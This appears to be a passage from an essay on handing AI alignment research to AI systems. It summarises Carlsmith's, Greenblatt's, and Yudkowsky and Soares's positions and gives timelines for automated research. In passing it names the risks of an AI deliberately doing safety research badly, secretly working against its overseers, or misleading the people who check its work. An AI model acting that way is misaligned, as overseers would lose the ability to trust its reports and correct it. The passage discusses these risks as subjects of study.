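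Carlsmith expects this to go best for experimental research, where researchers can measure whether a method improves a result. It is much harder for conceptual questions, such as whether a technique that works on today's models will still work on far more capable ones. Nobody can safely run that experiment in advance, and experts often disagree about the arguments. He would start by automating the experimental work and use the results to build better ways of evaluating the rest. He accepts that the plan could fail because people misjudge the research, because the AI deliberately does it badly, or because developers give it too little time and effort. As one measure of that effort, in one week of July 2026 Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work, and 12 per cent of the part that AI itself was driving. Anthropic regards these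 as conservative estimates, and some safety research needs little computing power.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the larger step of letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, along with managing other risks and making the strategic decisions. He calls this deferring. Competition may push people towards it whether or not they are ready. He would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because people can learn more about a system that is not too far ahead of them.

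For Greenblatt, the trust would have to rest on the system's character and judgment. The system must not be secretly working against the people who hand over to it. It must also think well about questions where nobody can check its answers, because an honest system with poor judgment could approve a bad successor in good faith. Christiano's agent A, which was supposed to share our values and estimate everything as well as we do, would meet Greenblatt's requirements. Greenblatt's proposal passes the problem of endorsing a smarter successor to an agent that may be better placed to solve it. That agent need not be flawless if it recognises its own weaknesses and builds no successor until it has dealt with them.

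Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their view, any AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem would be too capable for anyone to rely on its solution safely. They also doubt that the field knows enough to tell a good solution from a bad one. They think trust would require an understanding of these systems that nobody yet has, so they want an international halt to development.

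The dispute is over whether a system can be good enough to do the research but not yet good enough to mislead the people who check it. Today's systems seem to be in that range for much of engineering, where they speed up the work and people can see whether the code runs. This is evidence against the claim that a system's help can never be both useful and safe. It is weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research, where a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

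Even if the range exists, people may not have long to use it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. At twice the former pace, models would take one year to pass through a range that would once have taken two. OpenAI aims to have a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it does not yet know how to get safely from there to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors themselves.
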